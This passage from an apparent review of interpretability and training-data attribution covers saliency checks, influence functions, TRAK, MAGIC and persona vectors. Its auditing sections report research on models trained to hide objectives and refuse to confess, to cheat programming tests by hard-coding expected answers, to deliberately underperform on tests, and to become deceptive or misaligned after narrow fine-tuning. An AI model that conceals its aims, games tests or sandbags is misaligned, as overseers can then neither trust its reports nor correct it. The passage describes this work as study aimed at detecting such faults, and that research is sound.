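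In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used a simulated user instead of people. They added to product reviews ten artificial features that predicted the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of models that scored within 0.1% of each other in validation but differed by at least 5% on the test. The simulated user picked the better model more often with LIME than with a simpler explanation method. But the researchers had programmed it to recognise every artificial feature as untrustworthy, which a real builder may not be able to do.

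### Heatmaps of a network with random weights

A heatmap can reveal a fault in a model only if the heatmap depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrawing the heatmap each time. For the two-input wolf classifier, the gradient is the pair of weights, so randomizing the weights would change the gradient.

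Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which computes gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the digit's shape was no longer related to its label.

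Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. A bird's outline stayed visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed the difference. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures much like some of the heatmaps.

*Sanity Checks* does not settle which methods to avoid, because a method's result depends partly on the pictures used to test it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp now passed, as did plain gradients.

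### Faults in the data, the model and the test input

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in the training data, the model's weights, and the inputs at test time. They compared feature attributions from up to 15 methods.

| Fault | How the researchers planted it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in the data | Put all birds against sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest | Most methods emphasised the background |
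| Wrong labels in the data | Flipped 10% of the labels | Heatmaps looked similar whether a picture's label was right or wrong |
| Damaged model | Replaced trained weights with random ones | Guided BackProp and several related methods barely reacted to changes in the later layers |
| Unfamiliar test input | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other subjects | Heatmaps often looked normal, although the ranking of the pixels had changed |

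The methods had uneven success with the shortcut. Thirteen had similarity scores between 0.44 and 0.70 when compared with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the background, but two variants of the gradient scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient standard, which the researchers derived partly from each method's own heatmap of an empty background.

Zeiler and Fergus had examined AlexNet with one of the methods that barely reacted to damage. Their diagnosis concerned the first two layers, so this result does not directly contradict it.

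The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. Depending on the attribution method, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, 2 or 3 for one with a shortcut, and 1 or 2 for one trained on wrong labels. Participants rejected models mostly because the predictions were wrong. When the model had a shortcut, most participants noticed that the heatmap highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway.

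Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise the dogs themselves. Checking predictions this way does not reveal a typical shortcut, because a model that uses one still gives correct answers on the test photographs.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A builder who already suspects that a model relies on snow knows where to look on a heatmap. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*) tested what happens when the builder has no such suspicion. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of pictures.

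A behavioural test confirmed each fault. A network counted as faulty if adding the shortcut to pictures from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to the class with the shortcut. A sound network had to stay below 10% for all three shortcuts. This simple test works very well, but only for someone who knows which shortcut to add.

The researchers then scored the similarity between heatmaps, counting 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's gradient heatmaps scored 0.65 against an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag, which is useful for confirming a suspected fault. But the heatmaps of a sound network, which ignored the tag, scored 0.56 against the same ideal. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods that the impossibility theorem covers, scored 0.67 for the faulty network and 0.46 for the sound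 one. A builder relying on these heatmaps could easily blame a tag that the network did not use.

A builder who does not suspect the tag may look only at pictures without it. On such pictures, the gradient heatmaps of the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps do not reveal the tag, although 0.37 on their scale means the two sets looked quite different. This difference is little help in practice because a builder has no sound network for comparison. The methods were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and gives a more favorable assessment of some methods.

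Unlike the husky experiment, the 2022 study also had a control group. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
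|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. The researchers are right that a 3 is not a rejection, but their word "ineffective" seems slightly too strong for heatmaps and concept scores, which left the rating of the sound model at 4. The training examples lowered both ratings equally, so they only made people more cautious. The median fell below 3 only for people who had both a warning and concept scores, and those scores require someone to name the concept first.

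### A hidden objective in a language model

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour or a motive in a language model and ask investigators to find it. For one such game in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the game to test natural language autoencoders, describe how this training worked on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why. To win, an investigator had to discover the motive behind the behaviour.

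Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams in the original game found the planted fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier success at this task relied crucially on access to the training data. In a follow-up study by Bricken and colleagues, AI agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data.

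For the 2026 test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text, and a sparse autoencoder, both on general data that excluded the invented documents. The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that without access to the training data, agents with the natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without this autoencoder won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read descriptions of the activations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

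The natural language autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, while the sparse autoencoder did not help in either condition. The natural language autoencoder did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. These agents even outperformed those with access to all the data. The latter tended to assume the fault came from a later stage of training and searched there.

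Anthropic argues that the condition without training data matters, even though a company normally has its own data, because the data behind a real fault may be extremely rare, or no specific data may be responsible. Without the data, however, agents failed at least 85% of the time even with the tool. The researchers also chose which layer to read based on an earlier study that had located the relevant feature in the same model. When they trained autoencoders on a later layer, the descriptions mentioned specific biases but not reward models. A builder looking for an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose.

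### Explanations against better questions

While the 2025 game had one model with one motive, *AuditBench* has 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run and won if any of them was right.

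| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatically generated openings | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's messages, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with automatically generated openings | 51.6% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to its activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals and work by getting the model to write a large variety of text. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. None of the tools that read or changed activations helped.

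Those tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but two of the black-box tools each helped it do so in 15.

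A tool can show the right evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder displayed features about competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The honesty direction made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agents spent their time investigating those. These success rates depend on the skill of the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as well as the quality of the tools, and a stronger agent might use the evidence better.

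*AuditBench* does not show that questioning a model is always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game in which investigators, using only the models' outputs, could not identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Unlike the agents in *AuditBench*, builders usually have a copy of the model from before the latest training and can compare it with the current one. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used a language model to summarise differences between two models' answers. It did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and its descriptions were usually more general. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next token. This revealed hidden objectives introduced by fine-tuning, including some that earlier methods had missed.

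Methods that look inside the model have done better in some comparisons. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to report how fine-tuning changed its weights. This method identified a planted hidden topic far more often than asking 20 random questions did, and about as often as asking 20 questions from someone who already knew what triggered the behaviour. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a sparse autoencoder may find a "new" feature in a fine-tuned model when training has only rotated the direction of an old one, so builders should treat such features as hypotheses to check.

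### Easy faults and missing repairs

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they instilled each behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small part of what a model represents, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. The agent also knows that every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an agent would report a fault in a model that has none.

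Even when researchers plant a fault, they can't easily control how hard it is to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined models trained to follow decision rules and found that agents recovered the rules more often from more capable models. This was because some rules were simpler than they looked. Simpler rules were easier to find, and training a model to follow them did less damage to its other abilities. For example, a rule might approve a loan if income is high, unless the applicant is under 18. This rule has two steps, but if nearly all applicants are adults, income alone almost always gives the right answer.

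Researchers still have good reasons to use simple faults. *Pando* (2026) trains language models to follow decision trees over ten named fields, so researchers know exactly which fields matter and can check whether a tool identifies them. It argues that methods that struggle in this favourable setting are unlikely to succeed on real models. Success there is weaker evidence than failure, and *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cautions that results from existing tests may not carry over to practice.

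Most of these experiments also stop once someone finds the fault. For example, an agent that discovers a model's liking for chocolate and the motive behind it has not shown which training examples to remove or how the model would behave after retraining.

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied a fault they had not planted. In a collection of online posts about Christianity and atheism, irrelevant words predicted the label. "Posting", for instance, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A classifier trained on the posts scored 94.0% on held-back posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning read LIME explanations and marked words to delete, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. After three rounds, each taking a worker about 3.6 minutes, the classifiers did much better on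 the web pages, which no worker had seen. However, the experiment had no comparison group that chose words without explanations, for example from a list of the words most strongly associated with each label.

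## Retraining experiments that use explanations to choose data

Researchers can more easily make the comparison missing from Ribeiro and colleagues' retraining experiment when they choose whole training examples instead of words. They score each example by its estimated effect on a model's behaviour, keep or remove examples according to the scores, and train again with the same architecture and learning algorithm. They can then compare the resulting model with one trained on examples picked at random or by a simple rule.

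The best-known score is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced it to modern machine learning.

### Deriving the influence function

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on an example z of a model with weights θ. Training on n examples finds the weights that minimise the average loss. To estimate what one training example z contributes, Koh and Liang give it a little extra weight ε and ask how the minimum moves. The new quantity to minimise is

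average loss + ε·L(z, θ).

At any minimum the slope is zero. The slope of the average loss was zero at the old weights, and close to them it grows in proportion to the distance moved. If the weights move by Δ, that slope becomes about H·Δ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves. The slope of the extra term is ε·∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. The two must cancel:

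H·Δ + ε·∇L(z) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε·H⁻¹·∇L(z).

Each example makes up 1/n of the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting Δ by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the influence of the removal on that test:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n)·∇L(test)ᵀ·H⁻¹·∇L(z).

The training gradient measures how strongly the loss on z changes with the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the weights, which is large in directions where moving the weights raises the loss on the other examples only slightly. The test gradient measures how much that change affects the loss on the test example.

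Suppose a courier firm predicts delivery times as w minutes per kilometre, and the loss is half the squared error. Nine deliveries of 2 km took 10 minutes each. A clerk recorded a tenth, also of 2 km, as 20 minutes by mistake. The best fit to all ten is w = 5.5. The gradient for the mistaken record is then (11 − 20) × 2 = −18, and the Hessian is the average squared distance, 4. A test delivery of 1 km took 4 minutes, so its gradient is (5.5 − 4) × 1 = 1.5. The estimated effect of removing the mistaken record is

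1/10 × 1.5 × 1/4 × (−18) = −0.675.

Retraining without the record gives w = 5 and lowers the test loss from 1.125 to 0.5, a change of −0.625. For each correct record, the formula estimates a change of +0.075, a slight increase in test loss. The scores therefore identify the right record, and the estimate is close. It is slightly off here because the formula keeps the old Hessian, a tenth of which came from the removed record, and treats the test loss as linear.

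### Tests on simple models

Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits. They then tested the scores on faults they had deliberately introduced.

One model predicted which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The original data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving four, of whom three had returned. The model then began to misclassify children in the test data. The cause was hard to find from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. The influence scores for a misclassified child pointed to the four remaining children, who were each 30 to 40 times as influential as anyone else in the training data.

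Another experiment went on to repair the data. Koh and Liang flipped the labels on a random 10% of 4,147 emails in a spam collection and simulated a reviewer who could check only some of the emails. When the reviewer started with the emails that had the highest influence, they found more of the wrong labels and the retrained spam filter was more accurate than when they checked emails at random or started with those on which the model had the highest loss. The comparison with loss matters more, because a high loss is an obvious sign of a wrong label and takes almost no computation to measure.

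The researchers also used a version of the formula to find the tiny changes to a training photograph that would most damage one prediction. For each of 591 test photographs in turn, they altered one of the 1,800 training photographs, too slightly for anyone to see, and retrained a classifier of dogs and fish. This flipped the prediction for 335 of the test photographs. But they retrained only the top layer of the network, which is a logistic regression. In all these experiments, the trained part of the model was simple enough for the derivation to apply.

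### What goes wrong in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that it curves upwards there in every direction, and that training has reached it. Deep networks usually violate all three assumptions, and even the wolf classifier violates the first two. Any two weights that sum to 1 fit its original photographs perfectly, so the loss is flat along a line, H has no inverse, and the formula is undefined. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction.

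The formula can also fail when H has an inverse. Suppose the builder has added one photograph of a wolf on bare ground, which moves the weights to (1, 0), and wants to know what that photograph contributes. The classifier now fits it perfectly, so its gradient and influence are both zero, even though it is the most valuable photograph in the collection. If the builder removed it and continued training from (1, 0), nothing would change, because those weights also fit all the other photographs. But retraining without it from (0, 0) would end at (0.5, 0.5), and the classifier would rely on snow again.

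Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, call this difference the warm-start gap. They measured it in neural networks together with four other sources of error:

- damping, which keeps the estimated weights close to the original ones
- unfinished training, because a builder usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and retraining then changes the weights partly by fitting the other examples better
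- the straight-line approximation in the derivation
- numerical shortcuts, which are unavoidable because a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

The warm-start gap, damping and unfinished training caused most of the disagreement with retraining. In most networks, the remaining errors were at least ten times smaller, so better numerical methods alone would not have helped much. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, roughly how the current model would change if it stopped fitting one example but kept its other predictions. That estimate is still useful for finding wrong labels, but a builder who plans to retrain from scratch needs to know how the retrained model would differ without the example.

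*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Koh and Liang had reported a correlation of 0.86 between the estimates and the results of retraining for a convolutional network, but it had only 2,616 weights, and they retrained it from its trained weights instead of from scratch, which avoided the warm-start gap.

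### The linear datamodeling score

Removing one example from a large dataset usually changes a network less than a different random start does, which makes leave-one-out retraining a noisy test. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed testing attribution methods on larger changes. Their linear datamodeling score works as follows for one test example:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half of the examples.
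2. Train on each subset and record the model's output on the test example. They trained five models per subset and averaged the outputs to reduce the noise.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs, which compares only their order.

The result is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order and around 0 if they are no better than chance. Researchers average it over many test examples. For instance, suppose a method gives four training examples, A to D, the scores 4, 1, −2 and 0.

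| Subset | Predicted (sum of scores) | Actual output after training |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.6 |
| B and D | 1 | 0.7 |
| C and D | −2 | 0.2 |

The method swaps the two middle subsets. The rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8.

A high score is good evidence that a method can predict the results of retraining, but it is a limited guide for builders. Adding up the scores of individual examples assumes that each example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the data. If the wolf collection had two photographs of wolves on bare ground, removing either one alone would change nothing, but removing both would bring the shortcut back. No two fixed scores can add up to that result. The subsets are also random, whereas a builder removes examples because their scores are extreme.

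### Data Shapley, datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC

Retraining a model many times avoids the assumptions behind influence functions. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, applies the idea behind SHAP to training examples. It adds an example to many subsets of the others and averages the resulting gains in performance. The two photographs of wolves on bare ground would each get credit for the subsets in which the other is missing. Datamodels also need many retrained models. *Datamodels* (2022) found that their linear predictions almost perfectly matched the average outputs of newly trained models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

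Both methods take too much computation to use on large models. Park and colleagues estimate that sampling methods of this kind need thousands of trained models, and that accurate datamodels may need tens or hundreds of thousands.

TRAK needs only a handful of trained models. It treats a trained network's output as a linear function of its weights, which turns the problem into a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients. Random projection compresses each gradient from millions of numbers to a much shorter list while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. TRAK then applies a standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, averages the results over several models trained on different subsets, and sets the smallest scores to zero. On CIFAR-10 and a language task, it matched the linear datamodeling scores of datamodels with a hundredth to a thousandth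 of the computation.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function exactly. Training is a series of small updates to the model's weights, and each update depends on the examples used in it. MAGIC works backwards from the final model through all the updates to calculate how giving each example slightly more weight would have changed the test loss. It needs no Hessian and does not assume that training reached a minimum.

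When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, to follow instructions. For that model, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

Ilyas and Engstrom got these figures by fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples, so MAGIC predicted how one particular training run would have gone with different data. The earlier methods aim to predict the average over many runs, which averaging MAGIC over several runs could also give. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that small changes to the data have steady effects, and builders may have to modify theirs. Each test example takes three to five times as much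 computation as training the model once, which is modest for a single puzzling output but a lot for a thousand. Accuracy also falls as the change to the data gets bigger, and was clearly lower when the researchers removed 20% of the data. Keeping only the best 5% is a far bigger change than those for which the method is nearly exact.

### Finding the documents behind an answer

The builder of a language model may want to know which documents taught it a particular fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that they knew exactly which documents taught each one. TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC, an efficient approximation of the influence function,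 fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's recovery rate to almost zero. BM25, a keyword search method from the 1990s that uses no model, did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. The usual loss for a language model is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so a token that states a well-learned fact, with p = 0.99, gets only 1% of its full weight, while an incidental name with p = 0.2 gets 80%. They replaced the loss with −log[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient lacks this factor, and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. Depending on the method, these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

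They then ran the test that matters most to a builder. They removed the highest-scoring documents, retrained the model, and measured how much its accuracy dropped on an older benchmark of real facts. A larger drop means the method found documents that the model's accuracy depended on.

| Method | Drop with the usual scores | Drop with the new scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity (no Hessian) | 7% | 23% |
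| TRAK (new loss only) | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

TRAK, published in 2023, had good linear datamodeling scores on other tasks, but until 2026 it failed to identify most of the documents that mattered on this benchmark.

Documents that don't state a fact can still influence a model's answer about it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens with and without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern. This let them check whether a model had learned the property from those sentences before testing whether influence scores could find them. On average, the highest-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the property. A method can therefore do badly at retrieving the expected sentences and still correctly identify what shaped the model. A keyword search,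 by contrast, finds sentences about a fact whether or not the model learned anything from them. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Other recent work tries to make such searches faster or more direct. *dattri-LLM* (2026) is a software library that computes attribution scores for large language models about three times as fast as the fastest earlier libraries. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the finished model slightly towards and away from a text it has generated, then measure which training examples the model predicts better or worse.

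### Persona vectors

Builders can also use attribution to select training data for a particular purpose. LESS, a method that Xia and colleagues published in 2024, compares the gradients of candidate fine-tuning examples with those of a few examples of the target task and keeps the best matches. They reported that fine-tuning on the 5% of examples it selected often gave better results than fine-tuning on the full collection. However, LESS has to compute a gradient for every candidate, which takes about as much computation as a training pass over the whole collection. It also needs examples of the target behavior, which are hard to provide when the builder cares about a general tendency, such as flattery, that can take many forms.

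Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to represent such a tendency by a direction in a model's activations. The builder supplies the name of a trait and a short description. An automated procedure then writes prompts that lead the model to show the trait and others that lead it to do the opposite. The persona vector v is the difference between the average activations in the two cases:

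v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies this procedure to 53 traits and takes the averages over all the tokens of each response. To check that a vector affects behaviour, researchers add it to the activations while the model writes. Adding the sycophancy vector makes the model flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector makes it invent facts. As controls, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested random directions of the same size and vectors computed after shuffling the labels "with" and "without". Both had almost no effect.

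A builder can use the vector to screen fine-tuning data before training. For a prompt x with the training response y, the model first writes its own response, y′. The projection difference is

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where a stands for the average activation over a response. Suppose that v has length 1 and that a flattering training response has a projection of 2.5 onto it. If the model's own response has a projection of 0.5, the difference is 2, and training on the example would push the model towards flattery. If the model's own response already has a projection of 2.4, the difference is only 0.1, and the example has little left to teach.

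Anthropic tested this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with chatbots, using two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies on examples with high projection differences, examples with low ones, and randomly chosen examples. Compared with copies trained on random examples, those trained on high-scoring examples showed more of the trait, and those trained on low-scoring examples usually showed less. This held even after another language model removed every example that openly displayed the trait, so the vectors detected something that a plausible simple filter missed. For example, requests for romantic role-play scored high for sycophancy, and responses that answered a vague question without asking what it meant increased hallucination.

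The same vectors can make fine-tuning less harmful when a builder wants to keep the data. Anthropic added the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning and stopped adding it afterwards. Because the vector supplies the trait during training, the model can fit the bad examples without changing its weights to produce the trait itself. The resulting models behaved well and lost little or no general ability on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Subtracting the vector after a model had learned the trait also reduced the trait, but made the model less capable. Like concept ablation fine-tuning, steering during training changes the learning algorithm without changing the data.

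### Vectors compared with influence functions

Persona vectors and influence functions can both rank training examples, so researchers can compare them by retraining. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Concept Influence*, using the same two open models. They also combined the two approaches in a method called Concept Influence, which replaces the gradient of the test loss in the influence formula with the gradient of the activation along a persona vector. The method estimates how much a training example strengthens a trait, rather than how much it changes one particular answer.

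Kowal and colleagues used four fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were bad: offensive opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure computer code or wrong solutions to maths problems. Training on narrow faults like these can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They ranked the examples by each method, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained, and had another language model rate how "evil" the new model's answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

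Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The vector methods, which take less compute, beat ordinary influence functions when the bad data resembled the test questions, as the offensive opinions and medical advice did. On the maths mistakes, which have no obvious connection to evil, the simplest vector method sometimes failed completely. The researchers also trained on only the most harmful examples. For insecure code, this produced an evil score about ten times as high as training on the full dataset, which scored about 1.

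| Method | What it computes | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | Projection of the training response only | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | Training response minus the model's own response | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | Full formula for a test answer | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Full formula for a persona vector | 1,170 seconds |

The last two times exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference is a crude approximation of Concept Influence that ignores the Hessian and the way inputs share weights. The vector filter also drops the model's own response. Neither method accounts for how training changes the weights, which may be why both tend to be less reliable when harm spreads from an unrelated subject.

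Kowal and colleagues also filtered OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Nobody had made this data bad on purpose, but 2% to 3% of it is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter scored as safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. The vector filter needs the least computation of the methods, and it gave the best result on this collection. Both fine-tuned models' evil scores are very low on a scale of 100, though, so the main practical gain may be that 5% of the data was enough to get the same improvement in following instructions.

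### OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature

A persona vector requires the builder to name a trait in advance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI instead searched for whatever had changed inside a model. They fine-tuned the company's GPT-4o model on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice on subjects such as health, law or car maintenance. The model then gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. On 44 test prompts, 17.7% of its answers were misaligned in this way after training on insecure code, and 61.5% were after training on subtly wrong health advice.

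To find out why fine-tuning had made GPT-4o misbehave, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions on the model's activations and compared the model before and after fine-tuning. They then added or subtracted each of the 1,000 directions whose activity had increased most to see whether it affected the misbehaviour. The direction with the strongest effect responded, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed most of their misbehaviour.

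They propose that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Some of these characters are more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning can easily lower the loss by strengthening them. But the same characters also behave badly in other ways. The steering experiments support the claim that the feature affects behaviour. The explanation of why training strengthens the feature is plausible but harder to test.

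The most useful result for choosing data comes from training on mixtures of good and bad examples. The test prompts first revealed misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active with 5% bad data, so a builder who monitored it could have started checking the data much earlier. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model showed 0% misalignment on the main test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

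Someone who did not know what to expect would have found the warning harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues picked out the feature with the help of models they already knew were misaligned. When they ranked directions using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. A builder might therefore have found it by reading 100 descriptions, but would also have needed a way to decide which of them mattered.

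The damage was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, misaligned answers had fallen from 17.7% to 0.1%. Training on good health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not quite return to their original level even after 180 steps. The feature helped with noticing and understanding the problem, but the repair did not depend on that explanation, since anyone who knew that the model was misaligned could have tried training it on good examples.

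### A stock phrase in Tulu 3

Sparse autoencoders can also describe a dataset without reference to the model that someone will train on it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B only to read each document, and recorded which of about 61,500 labelled autoencoder directions the document activated. They then looked for pairs of directions that often occurred in the same documents despite having largely unrelated labels. A link between Croatian text and emojis, unlike one between "dog" and "pet", might be an accident of data collection.

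That pair comes from a test in which the researchers hid ten documents with artificial patterns among 990 ordinary ones. The sparse autoencoder recovered the patterns. A language model that read the documents and listed correlations found some of them in only one of ten attempts, depending on the order of the documents.

Jiang and colleagues then applied the method to the post-training data of Tulu 3, an open language model whose developers published their datasets. They found that maths prompts in a particular format were correlated with the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the response, and that Tulu 3 had learned to produce the phrase when given such a prompt. This search started from the data, whereas Anthropic's staff had investigated Claude's language switching by working back from strange replies. A builder could therefore run the search before training and decide whether to delete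 the phrase or vary the format of the prompts. The phrase is harmless, and a simple count of repeated sentences would probably have found it too. The method is more useful for patterns without fixed wording, such as the links between offensive language and mentions of race, gender or religion that Jiang and colleagues found in a collection of internet comments.

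## Training experiments that put explanations into the learning algorithm

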